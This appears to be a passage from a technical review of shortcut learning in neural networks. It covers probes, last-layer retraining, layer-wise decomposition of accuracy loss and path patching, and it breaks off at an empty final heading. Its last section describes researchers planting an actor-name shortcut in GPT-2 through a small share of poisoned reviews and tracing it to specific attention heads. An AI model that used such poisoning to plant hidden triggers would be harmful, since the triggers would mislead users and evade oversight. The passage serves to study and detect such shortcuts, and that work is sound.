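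The two sets of sick patients may also have differed in other ways. For example, patients with a drain may have had a larger collapse, which would be easier to see. The drain labels came from another network, which Murali and colleagues had trained on a different hospital's X-rays, so some were probably wrong. Still, the early peaks, the heatmaps and the gap in AUROC are reasonable evidence that the network used the drains.

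An early peak by itself shows only that an easy feature predicts the class, and in many tasks the core feature is easy. Ordinary handwritten digits have a low prediction depth even without an added shortcut. A network that sorted photographs into day and night would probably have an early peak too, because brightness is a legitimate clue. Murali and colleagues recommend suspicion mainly when the task is hard, and their argument about the X-rays depends on knowing that radiologists find pneumothorax difficult. Even a hard task can include easy examples, such as a completely collapsed lung.

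Comparing with balanced data makes the warning more informative. In the cow and bird photographs, the distribution for the network trained on skewed data peaked at the first layer. When Murali and colleagues balanced the backgrounds, the distribution moved towards later layers, which suggests that the background had caused much of the early peak. But making a balanced set requires feature labels, and anyone who has those can also measure accuracy in each group.

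### Diffuse noise and small squares

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested whether different shortcuts appear at different network depths. They trained ResNet-18 networks to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 chest X-rays, adding an artificial cue that was perfectly correlated with the disease. The cue was either faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. They trained another network on the same X-rays without a cue.

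After training the network, the researchers attached linear probes to its intermediate layers to predict the disease, not the cue. If *f*(*x*) is a probe's predicted probability of disease, the probe's confidence over a set of examples is Σ |*f*(*x*) − 0.5|, which is zero when the probe predicts 0.5 for every example.

On test images in which the cue no longer predicted the disease, probes on the networks trained with a cue were more confident than those on the clean network. The difference was extreme in the earliest layers for the noise, but appeared mostly in later layers for the squares. Boland and colleagues suggest that a network can detect noise with very simple features but needs more processing to identify a square.

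Despite the difference in depth, the networks relied almost completely on all three shortcuts. Those trained with noise or a fixed square found every case of disease in images that had the shortcut and none in images without it. Those trained with a random square found 99.5% of cases with the square and 0.4% without it. A search limited to early layers could therefore miss a shortcut that determined nearly all of a network's answers.

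In another experiment, Boland and colleagues penalised networks during training when the probes on their intermediate layers became confident. The gap between the shares of disease cases found with and without the cue fell from 100 percentage points to 35 for the noise, from 100 to 11 for the fixed square, and from 99 to 14 for the random square. This supports a connection between the overconfidence and the shortcut, although the penalty may also have changed the networks in other ways.

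The warning sign depends on the network and on how its training ends. It was weaker in DenseNet-121, a larger network, when the researchers used validation data with a balanced cue to decide when to stop training. It was much stronger when the validation data had the same correlation as the training data. They suggest that, with balanced validation data, training stopped before the large network had fully learned the shortcut. All their networks were convolutional, so it is unclear whether transformers behave the same way.

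These results suggest that shortcuts can involve later layers as well as early ones. In the drain example, one of the suspicious peaks was at layer 40. The network may also go wrong after the layer where a probe can first predict the class, since later layers have to pass the spurious feature on and the last layer has to give it weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the damage was spread through the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the core ones.

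### Why a decodable feature need not be used

A network may not use a feature that can be decoded from one of its layers, because decoding depends only on the layer's activations. Whether the network relies on the feature depends on how the network's answer responds when the feature changes.

Suppose a network's last representation has two numbers. The first, *b*, is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second, *w*, is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The network answers "waterbird" if its score is positive. If the score is 2*b* + 0*w*, the answer depends only on the bird, and if it is 2*b* + 3*w*, the answer always matches the background. A probe that predicts the background from the representation is 100% accurate in both cases, because the representation is the same and includes *w*.

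Similarly, refitting the last layer of a real network, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, can greatly change its worst-group accuracy without changing the representation or the result of any probe on it. In studies of medical images, Kim and colleagues could decode a patient's sex and then remove that information with almost no effect on diagnosis, and Brown and colleagues found that models that encoded age about equally well differed widely in fairness.

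A network may also use a feature that a linear probe fails to find. Suppose a layer represents the background by two numbers, *u* and *v*, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The numbers are equal when the background is water and different when it is land. No linear probe can classify the background with more than 75% accuracy, and a standard logistic probe will learn nothing because neither number alone is correlated with the background. But the next layer can compute |*u* + *v*|, which is 2 for water and 0 for land, and the network can base its answer entirely on this value.

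A nonlinear probe would solve this problem, but it can fail too. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on 32-bit strings with an easy, linear feature and a difficult one that depended on whether two bits were equal. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the networks already preferred the easy one when it agreed only 80% of the time.

Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task. They could decode the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. In this experiment, probes failed only on a feature that the network wasn't using. Some of the information remained, though, because a probe could still recover the value of a single input bit with about 80% accuracy.

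In one language model, a probe failed even though the feature it tested for affected the output. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sets of four physics problems that differed only in one irrelevant detail. One set asked for the kinetic energy of an object and mentioned that the laboratory floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. The model answered correctly each time, but the probability it assigned to the right answer was 2.8 times as high for the smallest floor as for the largest. In half of 140 such sets, the irrelevant detail lowered this probability by a factor of at least 1.65.

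A probe trained to identify which version of the detail a prompt contained scored only 0.532, close to chance. But the prompts within each set differed only in that detail, so it must have caused the change in confidence. Mishra and colleagues' main probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt. If this probe did too, it could have missed information that the model kept at the position of the number.

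### Combining many detectors

If each method has its own blind spots, it is natural to run several and count how many agree. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that does this with more than 20 methods, including probes, clustering, statistical tests and comparisons of error rates. The package tests whether a representation still contains information about an attribute, such as sex, after accounting for the class label. Because this tests only what the representation contains, a "shortcut" that the package flags may be a feature the model never uses.

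They tested 12 of the detectors on artificial representations made of random numbers. In some datasets, they shifted a few of the numbers between two groups by a known amount, measured in standard deviations. In others they made no shift, so there was nothing to find. Three detectors (bias direction, sufficient input subsets and demographic parity) flagged every unshifted dataset. Two more did the same when the representations were longer, one from 256 numbers and the other at 512.

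Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms. With 1,000 examples and 128 numbers in each representation, this rule found every shift of 0.5 standard deviations or more but missed every shift of 0.2.

The published results show that the seven-out-of-12 rule was stricter than a simple majority. Three of the detectors always flagged a shift and another four never did in this test, whatever its size, so four of the remaining five had to agree. One of those five, a geometric test, did better alone than the combined rule on the shorter representations, finding every shift of 0.2 and raising no false alarms. But it was also one of the two that failed on longer representations, so an analyst would need to know in advance when to trust it. Combining detectors protected against such failures but missed weak signals.

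On real chest X-rays, the counts were harder to interpret. Across the 11 combinations of image model and dataset, between five and eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, and between five and seven flagged age and race. Without the three detectors that always give a positive result, the counts fell to between two and five out of ten. In one model, a probe identified sex almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.990, but only six of the 13 detectors flagged it, so a threshold of seven would have missed it.

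No probe flagged race in any of the models, although other detectors did. Cajas and colleagues conclude that race is probably represented in a weaker or less linear form than sex, and that an audit based on linear probes could miss it. This is possible, but the evidence from the other detectors is weak. For the model with the 0.990 score, five of them flagged race on the same dataset, but there is reason to doubt all except one, a clustering method. Three always give a positive result, and a fourth flagged every artificial dataset without a shift when the representations had 512 numbers, while this model's have 768.

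## Dividing the accuracy loss among layers by retraining

A probe can show that a layer contains a feature, but not how much accuracy the network loses because of that layer. To measure this loss, researchers replace part of the network with layers trained on other data and test the new network's accuracy. In the simplest version, they replace only the last layer.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues use four steps:

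1. Train a network on skewed data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last one.
3. Fit a new last layer on held-out examples, with equally many from each group.
4. Measure the accuracy in each group again.

The old and new last layers receive the same representation. So if accuracy rises with the new one, the representation already contained the information needed for the right answers, and the old last layer had weighted it badly.

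On Waterbirds, the new layer raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so a set balanced across the four groups contains 532 pictures, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in each representation. To avoid overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and averaged ten classifiers fitted on different balanced samples. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%. Average accuracy, weighted by the group shares of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. With those shares, the background usually matches the bird, so a classifier that relies on it less loses some correct answers.

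Whether 92.9% is a full recovery depends on how well a network trained on clean data would do. In a related experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on several versions of the bird pictures and tested each network twice, once on the usual pictures with balanced backgrounds and once on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training pictures | Worst group, usual test pictures | Worst group, grey background |
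|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 91.9%, so the new last layer recovered essentially all of the lost accuracy, although the two experiments used slightly different training settings. The right-hand column also supports this, because even the network trained without any conflicting pictures recognised birds well when the background was removed.

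The last row shows that a network can have low worst-group accuracy without having learned the shortcut. The network trained on grey backgrounds can't have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy was about as low as that of the network trained on 95% matching backgrounds. Its errors probably came from having had no other backgrounds in its training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a class was close to the sum of two scores, one for the bird alone and one for the background alone. This helps explain why changing only the last layer works so well. The contributions of bird and background are nearly separate when they reach that layer, so changing it can reduce the background's contribution without losing the bird's.

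### Dividing the loss in two

With a clean network for comparison, last-layer retraining divides the accuracy loss into two parts:

*A*(clean) − *A*(skewed) = [*A*(refitted) − *A*(skewed)] + [*A*(clean) − *A*(refitted)]

Here *A*(refitted) is the accuracy of the skewed network with its new last layer. The first bracket is the loss from badly weighted features. The second is the remaining loss, which may come from worse features.

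Kirichenko and colleagues published the figures needed for this calculation for coloured handwritten digits. Each of five classes contains two digits and has its own typical colour, and the network is a small convolutional one. It reached 94.5% in its worst group when colour and class were unrelated. The division of the loss is then:

| Colour matches class in training | Worst-group accuracy, skewed network | Total loss | Recovered by a new last layer | Remaining |
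|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 9.4 points | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 66.0% | 28.5 points | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 40.8% | 53.7 points | 50.8 | 2.9 |
| 99.5% | 0% | 94.5 points | 80.4 | 14.1 |
| 100% | 0% | 94.5 points | 77.3 | 17.2 |

Up to a 95% match, a new last layer recovers well over nine tenths of the loss. Beyond that, the network's worst-group accuracy is zero in both cases, so it alone would not show that the features had become worse. The unrecovered part of the loss, however, grows to between 14 and 17 points.

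The examples used for refitting have to be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced examples from the training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached only 80.7%, compared with 88.3% on validation examples, probably because the network had memorised the training examples. In a further test, they left the rare groups out of the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%, even though the layers below had not been trained on those groups.

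### Networks trained to protect the worst group

If the accuracy loss comes mostly from how the last layer weights features, then much of the benefit of training a whole network to avoid shortcuts should come from a better last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with group DRO, which trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues introduced group DRO along with Waterbirds.

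On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. After the researchers refitted the last layer of both networks, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Across six image and text datasets, no special method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the examples used for refitting came from the same later years as the test images.

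Other training choices can also affect the weighting much more than the features. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tried, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after refitting. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a larger effect on Waterbirds, where a change in weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%. After refitting, the two networks reached 92.9% and 88.0%, so comparing their group accuracies before refitting would have exaggerated the difference between their features.

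Chest X-rays were an exception. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, with chest drains as the spurious feature, and found that retraining the last layer often helped little. They suggest that these networks already weighted their features well. If so, a lower score for patients without a drain must have another cause, such as milder disease or core features that the network never learned.

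### Where the recovered features came from

A successful refit shows that useful features are present, but not that the network learned them from the skewed data. Most of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took such a ResNet-50 and, without training it on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer on the balanced validation pictures. It reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. A larger and newer network, ConvNeXt Large, reached 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features.

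When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, without ImageNet pre-training, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, which refitting raised to 53.9%. The skew may not explain the rest of the loss, because 4,795 training pictures may be too few to learn what birds look like, whatever the backgrounds. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training pictures, refitting raised the worst-group accuracy of a network without pre-training from 39.8% to 85.0%.

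A similar problem arises with two-part images like those of Murali and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was zero, and training a new last layer made it high. This does not prove that the network had learned anything from the clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on the digits alone, and with a new last layer it distinguished coats from dresses with a comparable accuracy of 92.1%. Layers that detect the strokes of a digit evidently also carry some information about the outline of a coat.

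The result should therefore be compared with that of the same refit on the network's starting weights, or on a network that never saw the core feature. The networks passed this test when the link was weaker than 100%. On images of digits above clothes, where the two matched 95% or 99% of the time, refitting gave better results than it did on the network trained only on digits.

### When the core features are not learned

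In experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues found that core features were hard to recover only when the spurious feature both always matched the class and was far simpler than the core feature. One experiment used images with digits in the top half and cars or trucks in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the vehicle class, the network's features were about as useful for classifying vehicles as features learned from digits alone, which gave 61.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

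Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, found another condition, which concerns how noisy each feature is. In their mathematical model, a number *y* has to be predicted from a core signal *s* and a spurious signal *u*. In training,

*y* = *s* + core noise, and *u* = *y* + spurious noise

where the two noises have variances *c*² and *q*². At test time, *u* is pure noise with variance *q*². The best prediction on the training data gives the core signal the weight

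α = *q*² / (*c*² + *q*²)

and the spurious signal the weight 1 − α. So a network uses both signals, and relies more on the less noisy one.

Refitting the last layer can amplify noise when the representation has already mixed the signals. Suppose the representation is the single number α*s* + (1 − α)*u*, where *s* has variance 1. The new last layer can only rescale this number. If it scales the number up to recover *s*, it amplifies the noise in *u* by the same factor.

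If the core noise variance is 0.01 and the spurious noise variance is 0.04, α is 0.8 and the squared error after refitting is about 0.0125, compared with a best possible value of 0.01. If the two variances are swapped, α is 0.2 and the error is about 0.18, more than four times the best possible value of 0.04.

Ye and colleagues prove a general version for a two-layer linear network. When the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after long training and refitting is at most 1 + *c*²/*q*² times the best possible. When the core feature is noisier, the error has a lower bound that can be far above the best possible. Waterbirds is the favourable case, because the bird always determines the label while the background is wrong 5% of the time. In a medical dataset, the spurious feature could be the less noisy one, for example if a tenth of the recorded diagnoses were wrong but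 a mark on the image matched the recorded diagnosis 98% of the time.

They also tested this on two-part images, starting from ImageNet weights. Compared with refitting on the original ImageNet features, training on the skewed data first gave better results when the core feature was the less noisy of the two, and worse results when it was the noisier.

### Training clean and skewed networks side by side

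Last-layer retraining can be extended to earlier layers by retraining the last two layers, then the last three, and so on. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the balanced validation pictures of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% with a new last layer, 90.7% with a new last block of layers and 35.6% when they retrained everything. The low figure is a result of training millions of weights on a few hundred pictures, since the whole network contains at least as much of the damage as its last layer.

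More data alone would not make the comparison fair. Retrained layers may get a different amount of training or a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment) than the original layers did, and both affect which features a network learns. Retrained layers also start from finished features below them, whereas in ordinary training all layers adapt to each other as they develop. Any of these differences, rather than the data, could cause a change in accuracy.

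Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid this by training the networks at the same time. They divide each network into six blocks of layers. Suppose we want to keep the first three blocks of a network trained on clean data and train the other three on skewed data. The procedure is:

1. Start two networks, an anchor and a copy, with identical weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean training pictures, and make a skewed version of the same batch.
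3. Update the anchor on the clean batch.
4. Update the copy on the skewed batch.
5. Overwrite the copy's first three blocks with the anchor's.
6. Repeat from step 2 until training ends.

The copy's last three blocks learn from skewed data, on top of blocks that learn from clean data. Both networks get the same number of updates with the same settings, and only the data differ. The reverse setup trains the anchor on skewed data and updates the copy on clean batches, which combines early blocks from skewed training with later blocks from clean training.

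Let *E*(early, late) be the error rate on clean test data. *E*(clean, skewed), for example, belongs to a network whose early blocks come from the clean anchor and whose late blocks learned from skewed data. The added error from skewed training, *E*(skewed, skewed) − *E*(clean, clean), can be divided in two ways:

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Encoding contribution of the early blocks | *E*(skewed, skewed) − *E*(clean, skewed) |
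| Underuse of core features by the late blocks | *E*(clean, skewed) − *E*(clean, clean) |
| Forgetting contribution of the early blocks | *E*(skewed, clean) − *E*(clean, clean) |
| Amplification of spurious features by the late blocks | *E*(skewed, skewed) − *E*(skewed, clean) |

Encoding and underuse add up to the whole accuracy loss, and so do forgetting and amplification. When the late part of the network is only the last layer, amplification corresponds to the part of the loss that retraining this layer removes, and forgetting corresponds to the part that remains.

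Encoding and forgetting both measure the effect of switching the early blocks from clean to skewed training data. Encoding measures it when the late blocks are trained on skewed data, and forgetting when they are trained on clean data. The two measures correspond to the two orders in which the early and late blocks can be switched. Shapley values would average them, but Tsoy and Konstantinov keep them separate because the difference shows how the parts of the network interact.

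### A worked example

Tsoy and Konstantinov fine-tuned DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 pictures with a handwritten digit in the corner. In the version used here, the digit is clearly visible (their "strong" watermark) and matches the class in nearly every picture. The error on clean test pictures was 3.4% after training on clean data and 17.5% after training on skewed data, an accuracy loss of 14.1 points.

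The table shows how much of that loss is left when the network is divided after each block. The figures are sums of the published shares for individual blocks, with small rounding differences.

| Blocks in the early part | Early blocks clean, the rest trained on skewed data | Early blocks skewed, the rest trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 points | 0 |
| First 1 | 13.9 | 0.1 |
| First 2 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
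| First 3 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| First 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| First 5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| All 6 | 0 | 14.1 |

Training only the last of the six blocks on clean data, and the rest on skewed data, removes about 80% of the accuracy loss, leaving 2.8 points. Training only the first three on clean data removes about 81%, leaving 2.7 points. The blocks therefore can't each cause a fixed part of the loss, because the first three and the last would together account for 161% of it.

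They are consistent because most of the accuracy loss occurs only when the early blocks pass on information about the digit and the last block uses it, so preventing either one prevents most of the loss. This is clearest in the row for five blocks, where training the last block on skewed data does not reduce accuracy if the features below it are clean, but reduces it by 11.3 points if they are skewed.

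Tests on pictures where the digit always matches the class support this explanation. Using the digit reduces errors on these pictures. The skewed network's error was 0.3%, and the clean network's was 3.4%. With five clean blocks and a last block trained on skewed data, the error was still 3.4%, so the last block gained nothing from the digit, probably because the features retained too little information about it. With three clean blocks, the error was 1.3%, so the later blocks could still use the digit somewhat.

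### What the last block's "forgetting" means

For each block, Tsoy and Konstantinov report how much forgetting increases when that block is added to the skewed early part. For DeiT-Ti, the shares are 0.6%, 1.1%, 1.9%, 5.2%, 11.0% and 80.6%. A reader could easily conclude either that the network erases the core feature at the end or that the earlier layers had already erased it by then.

When all six blocks are in the skewed part, no block is left to train on clean data, so the forgetting contribution equals the whole loss by definition. The last block's share is the part of that loss that retraining only the last layer on clean data repairs. A large share means that the core features were still in the representation but the old last layer did not weight them properly.

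Only the 2.8 points of accuracy loss that remain with a clean last block measure damage to the features themselves, at least as far as a linear last layer can use them. Most of that damage appears in the fourth and fifth blocks. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe deep layers as mostly forgetting core features. This is accurate under their definition, but the last layer is failing to use core features that are still present in its input.

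The absolute losses can also change differently from the shares. Under the milder skew, in which the digit matches the class less often, DeiT-Ti lost only 5.2 points, and the last block's share of forgetting was 63.7%, compared with 80.6% under the stronger skew. The stronger skew still damaged the features more, since the loss that remained with a clean last block rose from about 1.9 points to 2.8. The last block's share grew because the loss from bad weighting rose much more, from about 3.3 points to 11.3.

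### Patterns across datasets and networks

The experiments covered DeiT-Ti and three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ConvNeXt-T), with three kinds of spurious feature. For CIFAR-10 it was the digit, and for Waterbirds the background. For CelebA, Tsoy and Konstantinov dropped pictures until gender no longer predicted hair colour, then made the skewed version by replacing blond men with blond women and other women with other men. Here are the results for fine-tuned networks when the replacement rate was 127 in 128:

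| Dataset | Network | Total loss | Removed by clean first three blocks | Removed by a clean last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong digit | DeiT-Ti | 14.1 points | 81% | 80% |
| | ResNet-18 | 21.0 points | 39% | 76% |
| | VGG-11 | 45.2 points | 19% | 75% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 9.7 points | 30% | 80% |
| Waterbirds | DeiT-Ti | 17.9 points | 51% | 68% |
| | ResNet-18 | 16.1 points | 37% | 67% |
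| | VGG-11 | 22.8 points | 33% | 67% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 10.1 points | 25% | 80% |
| CelebA | DeiT-Ti | 14.6 points | 16% | 84% |
| | ResNet-18 | 13.5 points | 7% | 80% |
| | VGG-11 | 15.3 points | 13% | 67% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 15.0 points | 5% | 88% |

A clean last block removes between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of the accuracy loss in every case. This broadly agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' results, though they recovered nearly all of it on Waterbirds. The links in their data were weaker, and they measured worst-group accuracy instead of overall accuracy on clean data, so the figures are not directly comparable.

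The effect of clean early blocks varies far more. The networks encode the digit early, especially the transformer, while in CelebA about 60% of the encoding contribution appears in the fifth block of all four networks. A small digit in a fixed corner needs little processing, whereas recognising gender depends on many parts of a face.

The last block plays a large role in forgetting even without pre-training. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained ResNet-18 from random weights, the last block's share of forgetting was still 74% for the strong digit and 66% for Waterbirds. Encoding, however, did change. In DeiT-Ti, the first block contributed almost nothing to encoding after pre-training, but when the network was trained from scratch, that block contributed 24% for the strong digit and 75% for the faint one.

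An earlier workshop paper by Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, examined different versions of a small patch in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Patches affected deeper layers more when they appeared on every picture of a class rather than only some, and when they were tied to a single class. So even for one kind of cue, where the damage occurs depends on how the cue is distributed.

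To find out what determines where accuracy is lost, Tsoy and Konstantinov calculated how much each factor explains of the variance in the blocks' shares of the loss. For encoding, the dataset explained 45.7% and the type of network 26.3%. For forgetting, the main factors were the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), at 33.5%, and the strength of the skew, at 21.0%.

The paper gives conflicting figures for pairs of factors. In its introduction, dataset and network together explain 87.0% of the variance in encoding, and skew and optimiser together explain 62.3% of the variance in forgetting. In the results section, the figures are 83.8% and 57.0%. The latest version, from November 2025, still contains both sets of figures. The separate effects add up to only 72.0% and 54.5%, perhaps because the joint figures also include interactions between the factors. The main factors in fine-tuned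 networks are the same in every version. In networks trained from scratch, however, dataset and network type were the main factors for forgetting as well.

### Why single blocks do not add up

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested one block at a time. For encoding, they took a single block from the clean network and trained the other five on skewed data. For forgetting, they took a single block from the skewed network and trained the other five on clean data. Here are the results for DeiT-Ti with the strong digit, as shares of the 14.1-point loss:

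| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 0.1% | 33.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% | 25.4% | 0.1% | 151% |
| Forgetting | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | −0.2% | 3% |

The encoding shares add up to more than 100% because information about the digit has to pass through several blocks, and a clean block at any point obstructs it. The forgetting shares add up to almost zero because five blocks trained on clean data can make up for one bad block, so an analyst who looked only at the second row would wrongly conclude that no block matters.

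The last block's encoding share is only 0.1%, although a clean last block removed 80% of the loss in the earlier test. Both networks have five skewed blocks and a clean last one, but the blocks were trained in a different order. In the earlier test, the last block learned from clean pictures on top of skewed features, so it could learn to ignore the digit. In the single-block test, the last block came from the clean network, and the five blocks beneath it then learned from skewed pictures. Those five learned to pass the digit through weights that had developed for core features. A clean last layer therefore gives no protection if the layers below it can keep learning from skewed data.

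A block's share of the accuracy loss can be negative. When the fifth block of VGG-11 came from the clean CelebA network and the others learned from skewed data, the error on clean pictures was 32.5%, compared with 21.3% for the fully skewed network. The error was only 0.5% on pictures where gender always matched hair colour, so the network had still learned the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block was poorly suited to carrying information about gender, and that the other blocks compensated by mixing this information into the core features, which corrupted them.

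### Do the shares predict what helps?

If the shares describe real differences between blocks, they should help to predict which blocks to treat differently in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov retrained three of the networks on skewed data and changed the settings of one block or two neighbouring blocks at a time. They multiplied or divided the learning rate by 3, or the weight decay by 10. In a separate experiment, they briefly trained the network and then froze all blocks but one. A regression then related the share of the loss that each change repaired to the encoding and forgetting shares of the blocks involved:

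| Change | Variance explained by the regression | Shares significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 36% | Yes |
| Lower learning rate | 54% | Yes |
| Higher weight decay | 7% | No |
| Lower weight decay | 5% | No |
| All blocks but one frozen | 32% | Yes |

The shares are therefore related to the effects of learning rate and freezing. But separate terms for the first and last blocks account for some of the variance the regression explained, and the researchers did not test its predictions on new networks or datasets.

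The predicted effects are also modest. According to the published coefficients, dividing the learning rate by 3 in the second block of DeiT-Ti, which has a 40% share of encoding, would reduce the accuracy loss by about 4%, and multiplying it by 3 would increase the loss by about 11%. The shares are more useful for explaining where a shortcut lowers accuracy than for removing the shortcut.

### What the method requires

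The method needs a clean version of the data, preferably one that matches the skewed version picture by picture. Matching is easy with an inserted digit and possible with cut-out birds. In CelebA, the clean and skewed batches contained different people, so the networks' training data differed in more than the link between gender and hair. For most real datasets, making a clean version requires labelling the feature and then discarding many examples.

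The method also takes many training runs. A network with six blocks can be divided in five places, and repeating each of two measures five times at each place requires 50 modified networks for one dataset and one set of training settings. Tsoy and Konstantinov's fine-tuning experiments took about 790 hours on data-centre graphics processors, and training from scratch took nearly 3,000 more. Some single-block runs also failed because the modified network made more errors than the skewed network on clean data and more errors than the clean network on skewed data. This happened in 7 of 3,840 fine-tuned networks and 227 of 2,640 trained from scratch.

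The results depend on the order in which the blocks change and on where the boundaries between them fall. They also describe overall accuracy on clean data, where any gains in aligned groups offset losses in conflicting ones. One could apply the same subtraction to each group's accuracy, but the shares would be much noisier for small groups.

All the networks were image classifiers, and they were small by 2026 standards. Large language models usually have no clean twin, and training 50 modified copies of one would be far too expensive for most researchers.

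## Tracing the loss to attention heads in a language model

A method called patching copies activations between two runs of one trained network. It takes much less compute than retraining because it doesn't change the weights, and it can isolate parts much smaller than a block of layers.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to these lists in two ways. Its *attention heads* move information between tokens. For token *t*, a head gives each token *s* that it can read a weight α(*t*, *s*), with the weights adding up to 1, and adds

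Σ α(*t*, *s*) × *M* *x*ₛ

to the list for *t*. Here *x*ₛ is the (rescaled) list for *s*, and *M* is a matrix learned in training. The layer's *feed-forward* part, or MLP, then processes each token's list separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The model computes its answer from the final list for the last token, which is the sum of that token's starting list and everything the heads and MLPs have added to it. Researchers can therefore replace one term of the sum and see how the answer changes.

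### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in GPT-2 by making one actor's name go with positive film reviews and another's with negative ones. Only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews contained the shortcut. That is 0.3%, although the paper also gives the share as 0.03%. They then tested the model on reviews with the "good" actor, the original actor or the "bad" actor:

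| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.78% | 84.09% | 54.30% |
| Negative reviews | 33.43% | 69.91% | 87.41% |

A conflicting name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 points on negative ones, an average loss of 33.1 points. Because only the name changed, the loss directly measures the model's reliance on the name.

Matching names raised accuracy by 15.1 points on average. If half the reviews had a matching name and half a conflicting one, overall accuracy would therefore fall by only 9 points, from 77% to 68%. In a random validation set, where about one review in 350 contains the shortcut, the effect on overall accuracy would be too small to notice.

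### Path patching

To find out which parts of a model carry the effect of the name, path patching compares two inputs that differ only in that name. The two names should have the same number of tokens, so that all the other words stay in the same positions. Let *d* be the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on a review with the original actor and store the output of every head and MLP.
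2. Run it on the same review with the bad actor and store the outputs again.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one head's output with its output from the second run. Keep the other heads at their values from the first run, so that the change cannot reach the answer through them.
4. Record how far *d* moves towards its value in the second run.
5. Do this for every head and average over many reviews.
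6. Take the heads with the largest effects and search for the earlier parts that supply them, by changing only what those heads receive.

Suppose *d* is 1.2 with the original actor and −0.6 with the bad one. If patching one head lowers *d* to 0.3, that head alone reproduces half of the change.

Eshuijs and colleagues found that the first MLP and three heads in the last two layers mattered most. The heads are 11.2, 10.10 and 10.6, numbered by layer and then by head, both counted from zero. These "Label Heads" attend to the actor's name and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review.

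Patching these components together gives an estimate of how much of the change in accuracy they can produce by themselves:

| | Effect of the bad actor's name | Effect of patching the components alone | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | −19.5 points | −11.0 points | 56% |
| Negative reviews | +16.6 points | +11.4 points | 69% |

The name had a smaller effect here than in the first test, especially on positive reviews, so one can't apply these percentages directly to the 33.1-point loss.

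### The unexplained remainder

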